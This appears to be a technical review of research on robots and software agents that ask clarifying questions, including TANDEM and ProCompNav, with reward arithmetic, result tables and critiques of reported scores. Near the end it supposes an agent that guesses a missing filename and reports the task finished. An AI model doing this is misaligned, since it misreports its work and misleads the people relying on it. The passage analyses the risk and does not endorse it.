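The trained robot asked 2.6 times the minimum number of questions in unseen scenes and 2.5 times in unseen tasks, or about five questions for an errand that needs two. In some episodes of the unseen tasks, it asked between ten and fifteen. Its success rate fell as the number of questions rose to about ten, then went up again. Ramrakhya and colleagues take this as a sign that asking many questions eventually resolves the ambiguity, and fifteen yes/no questions are indeed enough to go through every colour and every table.

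The reward partly explains this. A question beyond the budget carries a penalty of 0.05, plus 0.01 for the step. Training also discounts rewards by 1% for each step of delay, which takes another 0.1 off a success worth 10. The total is about 0.16, so an extra question increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than about 1.6 percentage points, though few people would answer another question for so small a gain.

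To test how the number of questions affects success, the researchers trained separate agents with budgets of K, K+1, K+2 and K+4 questions, where K is the minimum the errand requires. Agents with larger budgets asked more questions and succeeded more often. An agent can exceed its budget, with a penalty of 0.05 for each extra question. Raising the budget by four questions therefore avoids at most 0.2 in penalties, or 2% of the reward for success, so it is surprising that it had any effect. Perhaps the change matters most early in training, when the robot rarely succeeds and small penalties make up more of the reward signal.

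Ramrakhya and colleagues present the budget as a way to suit people who want more or fewer questions. But each budget needed its own training run, so an owner who got tired of questions couldn't simply lower the budget.

The paper also scores efficiency:

efficiency = success / (1 + |relevant questions − K| + irrelevant questions)

An errand scores 1 if it succeeds with exactly the right questions, 1/2 if it succeeds with one unnecessary question, and 0 if it fails. The average score is expressed as a percentage.

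| Agent, on unseen tasks | Success | Question ratio | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with examples, complete text | 94.7% | 1.9 | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o with examples, partial text | 49.2% | 2.2 | 32.2% |
| Small model, supervised fine-tuning | 34.1% | 0.8 | 26.1% |
| Small model, reinforcement learning | 65.2% | 2.5 | 32.4% |

By this measure, the robot trained with reinforcement learning scored only 0.2 points higher on unseen tasks than GPT-4o with partial text. The trained robot brought the right object more often but asked more unnecessary questions. Its successful errands therefore had a lower average score, calculated by dividing efficiency by success, of 0.50 compared with 0.65 for GPT-4o.

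The value of that trade depends on the penalty for each extra question. The formula sets this penalty oddly, since one superfluous question halves the value of a success but a fifth hardly lowers it further. The trained robot compares better when the questions are counted directly. Its ratio was 0.3 higher, and errands require up to about four questions, so it asked at most roughly one more question per errand while succeeding 16 percentage points more often. Most people would accept that trade unless avoiding one question is worth about a sixth as much to them as getting the right cup.

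The efficiency scores may also contain an error. An agent that never asks can't score more than half its success rate, since every errand needs at least one question. For the agent with questions disabled, that limit would be 16.9% in unseen scenes, but the paper reports 25.7%. Success rates and question ratios are safer to rely on.

All these results assume that the simulator carries out each skill perfectly for the robot, and that the person always replies at once with a correct yes or no based on a complete list of objects. A real owner may have forgotten which table the cup is on, or may call the "dark table" the desk. Ramrakhya and colleagues chose these restrictions to find out whether a robot could learn to combine acting and asking at all. They found that a robot with a very small model could do so in a controlled setting.

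### Asking questions and moving a real arm

*Ask-to-Clarify* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removed one of those restrictions. Its system holds a conversation and then moves a real robot arm without relying on ready-made skills. If someone says "put the fruit on the plate" and there are several fruits on the table, the system asks questions until the person has specified which one, then picks it up.

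The system has two main parts, a planner and an executor. The planner, based on a 2-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, communicates with the user. It labels the instruction as ambiguous or clear, and if it is ambiguous, the planner asks a question and waits. Once it has worked out a complete instruction, it either starts the arm or refuses, for instance because the object isn't there. The executor turns the complete instruction and the camera images into movements.

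Training also has two stages. In the first, the planner learns from 1,150 conversations that a much larger language model wrote about photographs of the table. Each conversation has one to three questions and ends with a clear instruction. In the second stage, the researchers keep the planner's parameters fixed and train the executor on 410 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm by remote control. They also train an adapter that connects the planner and the executor.

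The arm was tested on 11 tasks, with 20 trials each. It had to put one of three fruits on a plate, pour from one of three cups, stack two blocks in the right order, or drop one of three cubes through a slot. A trial counted as a success only if the arm completed the task with the right object. Some of the competing systems received clear instructions, so they did not need to ask.

| System | Instruction | Success |
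|---|---|---|
| Ask-to-Clarify | Ambiguous | 82.7% |
| Large planner with π0, a pretrained robot policy | Ambiguous | 78.2% |
| Large planner with ready-made skills | Ambiguous | 8.6% |
| π0 alone | Clear | 79.1% |
| π0-FAST | Clear | 39.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Clear | 20.5% |

Ask-to-Clarify did about equally well when the researchers gave it the clear instruction from the start, so the conversation caused very few failures. It succeeded in ten more trials out of 220 than the large planner with π0, a difference that could be chance. Its planner is also 36 times smaller, which is a more solid advantage.

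Lin and colleagues included the system with ready-made skills to represent Ask-to-Act's approach, and its 8.6% success rate suggests that a simulator with perfect skills can hide problems in carrying out actions. The system used standard software to locate each object and calculate a path for the arm, which then moved without checking its position again. Small errors in the location ruined most attempts. The system failed every time at dropping the cube through the slot, while Ask-to-Clarify succeeded 50% of the time. Because it was a stand-in with a different planner, not the trained Ask-to-Act robot, the result is evidence about the skills but not about how well that robot chooses its questions.

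### Learning to move erased the ability to ask

The researchers froze the planner during the second stage of training because changing it, even partly, made it lose the ability to clarify an instruction. The system then failed every trial of the fruit task, whereas it succeeded in 93% of trials with the planner frozen. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before.

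It is easy to see why the planner loses the ability to ask questions in the second stage. Every demonstration comes with a clear instruction, so the planner never needs to ask, and the training doesn't penalise it for losing that ability.

One network may still be able to do both. The Ask-to-Act robot learned to search, ask and deliver in a single network because its reward covered all three throughout training, though it had skills to call on and didn't have to learn movement. Lin and colleagues might also have preserved the ability by mixing conversations into the second stage, but they report no test of this.

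Because the planner is frozen, it never adapts to the arm. When the researchers passed the arm a simple average of the planner's output, the codes for different instructions were more than 95% alike, so the arm couldn't distinguish "apple" from "orange" and failed every time. The adapter solves this problem by scaling and shifting the instruction's code according to the camera image.

Ask-to-Clarify is a weaker test of asking than Ask-to-Act. It based its practice conversations on photographs from the same 11 tasks it used for testing, and it is hard to ask a bad question when there are only a few fruits or cups to choose between. The robot also doesn't need to search, since every candidate is on the table in front of it. If the person wants something that isn't there, the planner refuses, and Ask-to-Clarify counts that as correct. In a home, refusing would often be a mistake, because the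 cup may be in the next room.

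## Putting a price on each question: TANDEM

The questions in Ask-to-Act were all yes/no questions, so it made sense to penalize each one equally. Counting questions becomes misleading once an agent can also ask for directions, because the answer to "Which way should I go?" can replace a search of half the building, while "Is it this one?" gets only a yes or no. In *Ask When It Pays*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave each kind of question its own penalty and discounted every success by the total. They also built an agent, TANDEM, that is given these penalties when it decides whether to ask.

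### One laptop among several

The agent starts in a simulated building with a goal such as "Find a laptop". Only one laptop is correct, and an average episode has about ten distractors. The benchmark contains 22,905 episodes in 262 scenes, and the researchers used 500 of the episodes for their tests.

They graded each episode as easy, medium or hard based on the number of distractors, how many are in the same room as the target, whether nearby objects help distinguish the target, and the distance from the start. Distractors in the same room make an episode harder because naming the room is no longer enough to identify the right laptop.

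The agent can take up to 20 steps and ask up to ten questions, and each question uses a step. A language model acts as the oracle and answers each kind of question from a restricted set of facts.

| Question about | What the oracle may reveal | Price | Value of a success after one such question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | What the target looks like and what is near it, but not its room | 0.182 | 0.83 |
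| Region | The target's room or area, but not its looks | 0.162 | 0.85 |
| Route | A hint in words about direction or layout, without distances or coordinates | 0.240 | 0.79 |
| Confirmation | Whether an object in view and within three metres is the target | 0.103 | 0.90 |

### Where the prices come from

Ideally, the price of a question would follow from its expected information gain. Calculating that requires the right probability for every possible target after every possible answer, which nobody has for a real building. Zhao and colleagues used the instructions people write for one another as a substitute:

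1. They took 3,677 records from each of five navigation datasets, including Room-to-Room and REVERIE. The records are route instructions, dialogues and descriptions of objects.
2. A small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, marked which of 17 kinds of cue each record contained, such as a colour, a room name or a turn. It rated each cue's importance from 0 to 1, judged how far it would reduce a searcher's uncertainty, and ranked the cues.
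3. For each kind of cue, the researchers combined the average importance s, the share of mentions h that the model judged highly informative, and the share of records r in which the cue ranked first:

   U = λ₁s + λ₂h + λ₃r

4. They averaged U over the cues that belong to each kind of question, counting common cues more heavily, and rescaled the four results to get the prices.

Directions such as "turn left" had an average importance of 0.80 and ranked first in 30% of records, which helps explain why route questions have the highest price. Cues that identify the target scored higher, at 0.91 and 42%, but they are grouped under appearance with weaker cues such as colour, which lower the average.

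The researchers fixed the penalty for each question before running any agent, so they couldn't adjust the penalties to favour TANDEM. Still, the data determine the penalties less precisely than their three decimal places suggest. The researchers chose the range of the rescaling, which sets the size of a penalty relative to the value of a success, so the annotations can't show whether a route question should take away a fifth of that value or a fiftieth. Many of the records also describe routes, where a turn of dialogue may matter more than it does to someone choosing between laptops.

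The prices reflect how much an answer reveals, whereas the penalty in the cup examples stood for the burden on the speaker. The most useful answers have the highest prices because the benchmark is meant to measure how well an agent navigates by itself. The person answering might set very different prices. Confirmation has the lowest price in the table, but the person may have to get up and look at the laptop, or at least open the robot's camera image. Three such interruptions could be more annoying than giving directions once.

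### What a question has to earn

If the agent stops close enough to the target, its score for the episode is

exp(−total price of its questions)

and otherwise the score is 0. Suppose it succeeds after one region question, one route question and one confirmation. The total price is 0.162 + 0.240 + 0.103 = 0.505, and the success counts as exp(−0.505), or about 0.60. The average score over all episodes is the weighted success rate.

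Each question multiplies the value of a success by a fixed factor, so it has to raise the chance of success by a certain proportion to be worthwhile. If p is the chance of success without the question, p′ the chance with it and w its price, asking pays when

p′ / p > e^w

For a route question, e^w is 1.27, so an agent with a 20% chance of success should ask if the answer would raise that chance above about 25%, while an agent with a 60% chance needs the answer to raise it above 76%. An agent whose chance is already above 79% can't raise its score by asking a route question. Weak agents can therefore get a lot of help before it lowers their score.

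The penalty for each question also affects which one to choose. Suppose an agent has found every cup that could be the target, and each looks different. One question about appearance identifies the right cup and leaves a reward of 0.83 for success. Asking "Is it this one?" about one cup after another leaves an average of 0.84 with three cups and 0.80 with four. So if walking between the cups doesn't reduce the reward, asking about each cup in turn is slightly better with three cups, and asking about appearance is better with four.

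### How TANDEM decides

TANDEM needs no training of its own. It works by prompting a model that handles images and text, in two separate roles.

The planner receives eight camera views, one for each direction, along with the goal, its recent moves and the number of questions left. It also receives two written records: a fact base of the oracle's answers, and a spatial memory that lists areas the robot has visited, unexplored openings, blocked moves and objects that might be the target. At each step the planner asks one question, stops, or chooses a view and names a place in it, such as the centre of a bedroom doorway.

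If it chooses to move, only that view and the name of the place go to the grounder, which picks one square on an eight-by-eight grid laid over the image. An ordinary program then converts the square to a nearby point on the floor and moves the robot there, turning aside if an obstacle is within 0.6 metres. Zhao and colleagues split the work this way because such models are poor at producing exact angles and distances.

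According to the paper, TANDEM asks only when the expected reduction in uncertainty justifies the price, but the planner never calculates either side of that comparison. Instead, it is given the relative prices and some rules of thumb. Under these rules, it should ask about appearance or region by the second step and about both by the fifth. It should also ask about the route at forks, and ask for confirmation as soon as a visible object might be the target. A separate rule triggers a route question if the robot has moved for several steps, is still far from the goal and hasn't yet asked for directions.

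The price of a route question may also not account for everything the planner receives. According to the prompt, once the planner has a route hint, the program reports whether the robot is making progress towards the hinted area and whether it is close enough to stop. If the prompt is accurate, one question priced at 0.240 gives the planner continuing feedback as well as a sentence of directions.

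### What the questions bought

The main tests used Qwen3.5-8B and counted a stop within 1.5 metres of the target as a success. The more common three-metre limit could include several laptops. GTA is an earlier navigation agent that also relies on prompting.

| Agent | Success | Questions per episode | Reported weighted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANDEM | 35.3% | 3.57 | 21.4% |
| TANDEM without spatial memory | 28.0% | 3.01 | 18.5% |
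| TANDEM without questions | 20.0% | 0 | 14.2% |
| TANDEM without either | 14.0% | 0 | 10.0% |
| GTA, asking freely | 26.7% | 8.25 | 6.4% |
| GTA, with TANDEM's rules for asking | 26.0% | 3.44 | 15.9% |

GTA asked less than half as many questions and lost only 0.7 percentage points, or three or four episodes out of 500, so most of its questions had been useless. MapGPT and NavGPT also changed by less than a point when they asked about a third as many questions as before. The exception was the agent from *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* (Taioli, 2025), which fell from 18.6% to 13.0%. It had made 3.58 route requests per episode when it could ask freely and made none under the new rules, so it had probably relied partly on directions.

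The version of TANDEM that can't ask questions receives a full description of the target laptop at the start, yet it succeeds 15.3 points less often than the full version. The gain from asking must therefore come largely from help with finding and checking the laptop, not from learning which one the speaker wants. In one pair of runs, the version without questions searched several plausible rooms and ended up in the wrong wing of the building, while the full version asked one route question at a junction and went to the right wing.

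Better models succeed more often without asking many more questions. TANDEM reached a 41.6% success rate with GPT-5.4, asking about 3.7 questions, and 17.8% with the weakest model tested, asking about 3.2.

### A score that the formula rules out

An agent that asks no questions has no question penalty, so its success is multiplied by exp(0) = 1. Its weighted success should therefore equal its plain success, as Zhao and colleagues point out. But for TANDEM without questions, they report a weighted success of 14.2% and a plain success of 20.0%. When it also lacks spatial memory, the figures are 10.0% and 14.0%.

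Both scores are about 0.71 times what they should be. That factor is almost exactly exp(−0.344), the discount for one appearance question and one region question, so the researchers may have applied it to these agents for the description they received. The paper doesn't mention doing this. The discount also doesn't fit the results at three metres quite as well, where it would reduce a success rate of 49.2% to 34.9% but the reported figure is 34.2%.

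The discrepancy affects the main conclusion. With the formula as written, the version without questions scores 20.0%, so TANDEM's lead shrinks from 7.2 points to 1.4. At three metres, the version without questions scores higher, 49.2% to 40.8%. It would be reasonable to penalise the description, since somebody has to supply it. But then whether asking questions improves the score under these penalties depends largely on how large the penalty for a description given in advance should be.

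### When and where TANDEM asks

TANDEM asks about the region almost once per episode and about appearance in only about a fifth of episodes, mostly during the first 30–40% of the run. It asks for confirmation an average of 1.10 times per episode. A few of these requests come about 30% of the way through, when the robot checks objects in the wrong room, but most come near 80%, when it thinks it has arrived.

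Route questions average 1.28 per episode and are spread fairly evenly over time. They cluster in long corridors and at junctions and dead ends, and only 7% occur inside closed rooms. About two thirds are about where the target's room is, a quarter are about how rooms connect, and a tenth are direct requests for a route.

TANDEM asks an average of 5.33 questions in hard episodes and 2.32 in easy ones. Most of the increase comes from confirmations, which rise from 0.05 to 2.60, while route questions rise from 1.05 to 1.56. When there are many laptops, TANDEM mostly checks them one by one. At 0.103 each, 2.60 confirmations cost 0.268, more than one appearance question costs. Asking for a description might have cost less if TANDEM could recognise the laptop from it.

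Much of this timing follows the prompt's instructions to ask about the region early and about the route at forks. This shows that the model can follow those rules, but not that it worked out for itself when a question is valuable. The planner does depart from the prompt by neglecting questions about appearance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the original description of the target is usually enough, but "Find a laptop" doesn't describe any particular laptop. More likely, directions bring TANDEM to the right room, where it can identify the target by asking for confirmation.

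The researchers also compared how much new area the robot explored before a route question and over a similar stretch after the answer. It explored 21.9% less after the answer in easy episodes and 47.5% less in hard ones. Because both measurements come from the same run, some of the drop might have happened without an answer.

### An agent that asks before it has seen the candidates

Before TANDEM's benchmark, *VL-LN Bench* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combined questions about attributes, routes and candidates in whole houses. The agent is told "Search for the chair" and has to find the right chair. Each answer about a route covers the first four metres of the shortest path.

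They count all questions equally. Their measure takes the agent's success rate with limits of one to five questions, subtracts its rate without questions from each, and averages the five gains. Their trained agent succeeded 15.4% of the time without questions and 15.8%, 18.6%, 18.0%, 18.2% and 20.2% of the time as the limit rose from one to five, for an average gain of 2.76 points.

The first question added only 0.4 points, probably because of how the agent was trained. It learned partly from 11,661 runs in which a program began by asking about the target's colour, texture, material, shape or position, chosen at random, before the search had found any candidates. An agent that copies this program can't learn which attribute tells the chairs apart.

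On 100 episodes, pairs of people succeeded 93% of the time with about two questions. The trained agent succeeded 16% of the time when a person answered it and 17% with the simulated oracle, so the quality of the answers did not explain its low success rate. People also made the mistake that a partial view encourages. In one run that a pair of people failed, the searcher saw a single candidate in a room and stopped there without asking.

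### Turning answers into marks on a map

Cao and colleagues got far more from the first question on the same benchmark. Their agent, SAIN, keeps each answer in a form that continues to affect its choices:

- It adds descriptions to a list of facts about the target, and compares every candidate with that list.
- It matches a route answer to a path on its own map. Unexplored places on that path then count for up to four times as much when it decides where to go next. A weaker preference for the same direction lasts for the rest of the search.
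- It labels a candidate as confirmed or rejected after a yes or no, so that it doesn't return to the wrong chair.

Without the extra weight for the suggested path, success fell from 25.4% to 19.0%. The researchers also limited which questions SAIN could ask. In their example, the answer to "What does the washing machine look like?" also names the storage room, so the last column below applies TANDEM's prices for both appearance and region. This column is a rough estimate based on the average number of questions.

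| Questions allowed | Success | Questions asked | Rough weighted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 0 | 11.6% |
| One about the target | 20.6% | 1.00 | 14.6% |
| The same, and up to three about the route | 22.6% | 2.67 | 10.7% |
| The same as the second row, and up to three confirmations | 17.4% | 1.84 | 11.3% |
| One about the target, and any number of the others | 25.4% | 4.58 | 12% or less |

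Success rate alone favours the agent that asks most. With TANDEM's penalties for asking, only the first question is worthwhile. Cao and colleagues say confirmations did poorly because such questions help only after the search has found a plausible candidate. That would explain the lack of a gain but not the drop of 3.2 points, which may partly be chance.

### Keeping answers for the next errand

More recent agents have surpassed these results. The model in *GG-Nav* (2026), which was fine-tuned for navigation, succeeded in 42.0% of episodes on the same benchmark and asked an average of 3.01 questions. The agent in *Ask to Evolve*, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes and asked an average of 3.21.

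Those two question counts aren't comparable. The guide in *Ask to Evolve* is a second copy of the model that sees the target, the agent's position and the shortest path. A single question to it can request several kinds of help. In one episode, the agent asks what distinguishes the intended table and which direction it is in. The guide describes a pale stone table under an arch and tells the agent to turn left along a narrow aisle. That counts as one question, but its price under TANDEM would be at least 0.422.

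The guide also helps the agent stop in the right place. When the researchers ended each run at the first question about whether the agent had arrived, success at finding everyday objects fell from 100% to 69%. They don't report this test for the benchmark with look-alikes.

The agent's main novelty is that it keeps answers after the errand is over, along with pictures and descriptions of the place where it received them. On 100 Room-to-Room routes, it succeeded 86% of the time without questions or earlier memories, and 100% of the time when it could ask. When it repeated the routes using its memories and no questions, it again succeeded every time, and its SPL rose from 82.2% on the first visit to 93.3%. Because the routes were the same, the experiment shows that the agent can reuse an answer, but not that an answer helps with a different errand in the same building.

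Weighted success does not reflect this kind of saving, because it applies the full penalty for a question to the episode in which the agent asks it. If a robot asks once where the storage room is and uses the answer on five errands, the average penalty per errand is a fifth of the penalty for one question. Other answers may not be reusable, such as which cup the speaker wants today.

Even facts about the building can go out of date. In a physical test, the robot left room 625 through an open door, travelled about 87 metres to a lift, and used its stored record to find the way back. By then someone had closed the door, and the robot had to ask a nearby person to open it.

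## Finding the candidates before asking: ProCompNav

A robot that has seen only one cabinet can ask what colour the owner's cabinet is, but it doesn't know whether colour will distinguish that cabinet from the others in the home. The agent that Taioli and colleagues built for CoIN (Collaborative Instance Object Navigation) has the same problem. In this task, an agent is told only "Find the cabinet" and can question the user freely as it searches. *ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead has the agent find several cabinets first and then ask about the differences between them.

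### Judging one object at a time

CoIN's benchmark has 1,649 episodes in scans of real homes, with about five distractors in each. A model that can see a picture of the target plays the user. The agent's method, AIUTA, runs whenever an object of the right category comes into view:

1. One model describes the object, and a second model asks it for missing details. The first model then has to confirm each detail with "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and the agent drops any detail for which the probabilities of these three answers are too evenly spread.
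2. The second model compares the description with what the user has said so far and scores the match from 0 to 10.
3. At 7 or above, the agent accepts the object and stops. Below 5, it moves on without troubling the user. In between, it asks an open question, such as what colour or finish the cabinet has.

In a separate set of episodes, checking details and skipping poor matches together raised success from 9.2% to 14.5% and cut the number of questions from 3.6 to 1.7. On the benchmark itself, AIUTA succeeded in only 7–14% of episodes, depending on the set. The navigation method it builds on, which can't ask questions, almost always failed.

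The problem is the fixed passing score. Suppose the owner says the cabinet is white and wooden, and three of the six cabinets in the home are both. The first of those three that the agent finds will score highly and end the search, though it has only a one in three chance of being right. When Kwon and colleagues ran AIUTA, it often chose a distractor within the first 100 steps or reached the 500-step limit without choosing anything.

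Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues (2026) tested the questioning without the navigation in *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy*. Their agents saw a series of look-alike images and had to accept, reject or ask about each one. AIUTA made 30% of these decisions correctly and took about three minutes per episode. A smaller model that the researchers trained reached 45% in about a second. It reached only 6% when the request named only a category, because it tended to decide without asking. Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model, reached 93%, so AIUTA's models, as well as its method, probably contributed to its poor result.

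### From a pool to a single object

ProCompNav explores until it has found five candidates, or until step 400 if it finds fewer. It treats two sightings as the same object if their 3D shapes overlap enough, and writes one description of each candidate from up to six views. It then narrows the pool:

1. It finds two candidates that closely resemble each other, by repeatedly setting aside the one least like the rest.
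2. A language model lists properties that both members of the pair share, such as "has a TV on top".
3. Another model scores how strongly each candidate's description supports each property. The agent picks the property with the largest gap between the pair's average score and that of the other candidates.
4. Any other candidate that clearly has the property joins the pair.
5. The agent asks the user whether the target has the property. A "yes" removes the candidates outside the group, and a "no" removes those inside it.
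6. The agent repeats these steps until one candidate is left, with a limit of four questions.

The property doesn't have to be unique to the target. It only has to divide the pool, which is much easier to arrange.

Suppose the pool holds eight cups, each equally likely to be the target. Four are next to the sink and four are elsewhere. Each group has two blue cups and two of other colours, and one cup in each of these pairs has a handle. Asking about the sink leaves four cups, then asking about the colour leaves two, and asking about the handle leaves one. This takes three questions whichever cup the owner wants.

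Now suppose the agent begins by asking whether the cup is striped, and only two are. A "yes" leaves two cups and one more question. A "no" leaves six, which need another 2⅔ questions on average. The overall average is

¼ · 2 + ¾ · 3⅔ = 3.25

The table assumes that all later splits are as even as possible.

| First question | Cups left after yes / no | Expected information gain | Average number of questions | Most questions |
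|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it next to the sink?" | 4 / 4 | 1 bit | 3 | 3 |
| "Is it striped?" | 2 / 6 | 0.81 bits | 3.25 | 4 |
| "Does it have a chipped rim?" | 1 / 7 | 0.54 bits | 3.5 | 4 |

One uneven split therefore adds few questions. This matters because ProCompNav starts from a pair and usually ends up asking about just those two candidates. With five candidates, this gives a split of two and three, which is as even as possible, and the agent needs 2.4 questions on average. With ten, it could need five questions, more than it may ask.

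### When the target is not in the pool

Suppose the owner wants a ninth cup, which is in a bedroom the robot hasn't entered. The owner truthfully answers that the cup isn't next to the sink, is blue and has no handle. Exactly one of the eight cups fits those answers, so the robot brings that one. Every possible series of answers leads to some cup in the pool, and the robot gets no sign that the right one is missing.

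*Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) distinguishes this problem from unclear intent. An incomplete view can leave the target out of the candidates, and the agent then needs to inspect more of its surroundings. ProCompNav resumes exploring only if no property divides the remaining candidates and the user says "no" to a property they all seem to share. It could catch more of these mistakes by asking about one more property of the last cup before accepting it.

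In the largest set, which has 831 episodes, the agent failed 634 times, 436 of them because the target was missing from the candidate pool. When the pool did contain the target, the agent chose it about two thirds of the time, but failed to reach it in 64 of those episodes. In the remaining 134 failures, the agent discarded the target while asking questions. More than half of these errors came from descriptions that omitted a property or invented one.

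The agent also recorded the target as two or more separate candidates in about half of the pools that contained it. A pool of five candidates may therefore hold fewer than five objects, and the agent may waste a question trying to distinguish two entries for the same object.

### What the pool and the comparison each added

Kwon and colleagues reran AIUTA with the same 8-billion-parameter model that ProCompNav uses. They also built an agent that collects a pool of candidates, as ProCompNav does, but asks an open question about each candidate and scores it separately. None of the three agents needed training. The last three columns cover the set of 831 episodes, whose object categories also occur in the benchmark's training data.

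| Agent | Success, seen categories | Success, new categories | Length of user's answers (tokens) | Questions | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUTA | 10.5% | 8.9% | 109.5 | 1.2 | 4.5% |
| Pool, scored separately | 17.5% | 13.3% | 460.2 | 4.1 | 5.1% |
| ProCompNav | 23.7% | 17.0% | 4.2 | 2.2 | 7.0% |

Collecting a pool and comparing its members contributed about equally to success in the seen categories. ProCompNav took about as many steps per episode as AIUTA (257 and 262 in separate runs), partly because AIUTA often searched until time ran out. But ProCompNav's successful trips were less direct, with an average path efficiency (SPL divided by success rate) of 0.30, compared with 0.43 for AIUTA's.

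The short answers did not cause the higher success rate. When the agent that scores candidates separately switched to yes/no questions, the answers shrank from 460 tokens to 7.5, but the success rate stayed almost the same, at 17.2%. A test of three ways of choosing yes/no questions showed that the choice of question mattered more.

| Basis for choosing the question | Success | Questions | Episodes that reached the limit of four |
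|---|---|---|---|
| The category and earlier answers only | 14.1% | 3.0 | 56% |
| One candidate's description as well | 19.6% | 2.7 | 31% |
| Comparison of the candidates | 23.7% | 2.2 | 2% |

Success fell to 20.6% when a standard clustering method replaced the similar pair, and also when the language model chose the property without the scoring model. Success was 21.8% without step 4, which moves matching candidates into the group, and 23.1% with only one view of each object. With 831 episodes, the standard error of each rate is about 1.5 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

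With yes/no questions, one wrong answer can permanently eliminate the target. Reversing 20% of the answers lowered ProCompNav's success rate to 17.1%. The agent that scored candidates separately stayed at 16.9% when 20% of its answers contained an error, since a long answer with one wrong detail still contains several correct ones. Replacing 20% of the answers with "I don't know" hurt ProCompNav less, because it could ask about another property, and it succeeded in 21.2% of episodes.

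TextNav is a benchmark that gives a full description at the start and allows no questions, so ProCompNav takes the properties from the description. It also checks the last candidate against the whole description and resumes the search if they don't match. It succeeded in 28.5% of episodes, compared with 26.2% for the best earlier method, Context-Nav, but its SPL was lower (6.9% against 9.1%). Comparing candidates helped the agent choose but made its route longer.

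### Which questions people preferred

Kwon and colleagues ran two online studies, each with 20 participants. In the first, people looked at a picture of a target and answered questions from both kinds of agent. All 20 preferred the yes/no questions, and they took a median of 2.7 seconds to answer one, compared with 9.3 seconds for an open question. But each person answered 13 yes/no questions and 27 open ones, because the researchers kept the number each agent had originally asked. Some participants may have preferred the yes/no questions because there were fewer of them.

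In the study, about 89% of people's open answers had three words or fewer, whereas the simulated user wrote whole paragraphs. The hundredfold difference in answer length between the two pool-based agents therefore greatly exaggerates how much typing or talking a real person would save.

The second study compared waiting nearly three minutes and then answering three yes/no questions in a row with answering three questions about a minute apart. Participants could do other work while they waited. Fourteen preferred the questions together and six preferred them spread out. This is weak evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time if people had no preference. The participants were also all Koreans in their twenties or thirties who volunteered through the researchers' contacts.

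A question can be brief without being yes/no. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) had a robot offer a list, as in "the red, orange or white one?" If eight cups come in four colours, two of each, asking for the colour gives 2 bits of information and leaves two cups. One more question identifies the right cup, so the robot needs two questions instead of the three it would need with yes/no questions.

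Their robot asks about the attribute with the highest expected information gain and breaks ties by how readily people recall each attribute. In a survey of 1,200 people, colour ranked first for cups, printed text for books and drinks, and shape for soft toys, while size came last for everything. The robot identified the target from a single answer in 88.5% of cases, compared with 79.4% when a model wrote its questions freely. People also found the robot's attribute questions the easiest to answer. But because ease only breaks ties, the robot will choose an awkward question over an easy one that is slightly less informative. The tests used photographs in which every candidate was visible, so the robot didn't have to find them.

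### When surveying first is the wrong order

ProCompNav's minimum of five candidates suits its benchmark, where homes in the largest set average 5.6 matching objects. With a minimum of four, success fell to 19.4%, and with six it rose to 25.5% but the paths were less efficient. In a home with only two cabinets, the agent can't know it has seen them all, so it keeps looking. In one successful run, it had found only two candidates by step 400 and travelled 43 metres to a target 4.5 metres from where it began. In another, it started 20 centimetres from a suitable place to view the target and travelled 28 metres before stopping there. Kwon and colleagues suggest adapting the minimum to the home. A robot trained with rewards, as in Ask-to-Act, could in principle learn when to stop searching.

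Surveying first also takes longer in a large building. Suppose there are six cups and the robot comes across them in random order. If it asks "Is this it?" at each cup, it finds the target after 3.5 cups on average. If it waits to ask until it has found five, it always has to search for all five, and one time in six the target is the cup it hasn't seen. The person answers fewer questions, and answers them together, but waits longer for the cup. The second human study kept the total waiting time about equal, so it didn't test whether people would accept a longer wait in return for fewer questions.

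If the user can name the room, the robot should usually ask for it before searching. Suppose there are two cups in each of four rooms. A robot that starts by asking "Which room is it in?" searches one room and asks one more question to tell the two cups apart, while a robot that surveys first searches all four rooms and asks three yes/no questions. Zhao and colleagues' agent asks about the room early for this reason, despite the penalty. If the user doesn't know the room, the robot has to search first.

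Adding detail to the initial request helps ProCompNav little. On 621 episodes, Kwon and colleagues added up to three true facts about the target to the request, and the success rate stayed between 21.7% and 22.4%. The agent used the facts to narrow its pool of candidates after collecting it, so they didn't help with its most common failure, which was never finding the target.

*ESearch-R1* (2025) treats physical movement as an action to use sparingly and argues that an agent can often consult its memory instead of searching everywhere. A household robot that remembers where it saw eight cups yesterday could start by asking questions to identify the one the user wants.

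## Software agents given incomplete requests

People also give incomplete requests to software agents, which work with files, databases and programs instead of rooms and cupboards. Suppose a manager asks an agent to calculate April's pay from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, and save the result as a spreadsheet. If the manager doesn't name the attendance file, the agent can find it by listing the contents of the HR folder. If the manager doesn't say what to call the spreadsheet, and the payroll software only accepts "april-payroll.xlsx", the agent has to ask.

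Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, make the same distinction when they rate how easily an agent could recover a missing detail. They treat an input file's name as discoverable, because the agent can list the folder, but a specific output filename as something the user must supply. As with the cups, whether the agent needs to ask depends on the surroundings. If the folder held three attendance files for April, the agent would have to ask which one to use, while a file called "march-payroll.xlsx" would be a strong hint about what to name the new spreadsheet.

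The agent can also guess the missing detail. It can save the file as "payroll.xlsx" and report that it has finished, and if the guess is wrong, people may not notice until payday.

### Deleting details from complete requests

Pu and colleagues took complete tasks from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests whether agents can use a range of software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of code repairs. In all three, the agent acts in an environment that it can also inspect. The researchers made the incomplete versions in six steps:

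1. They kept tasks on which models did reasonably well with the complete request.
2. A language model picked out the pieces of information in each request and labelled them as goal (what to produce), input (where the data are), constraint (rules and limits) or context.
3. The model rated from 0 to 1 how critical each piece was and how easily an agent could guess it. Its priority was criticality × (1 − guessability), so a critical output filename scores 1 and a critical input filename 0.5.
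4. The model deleted one or two pieces and tidied the sentence.
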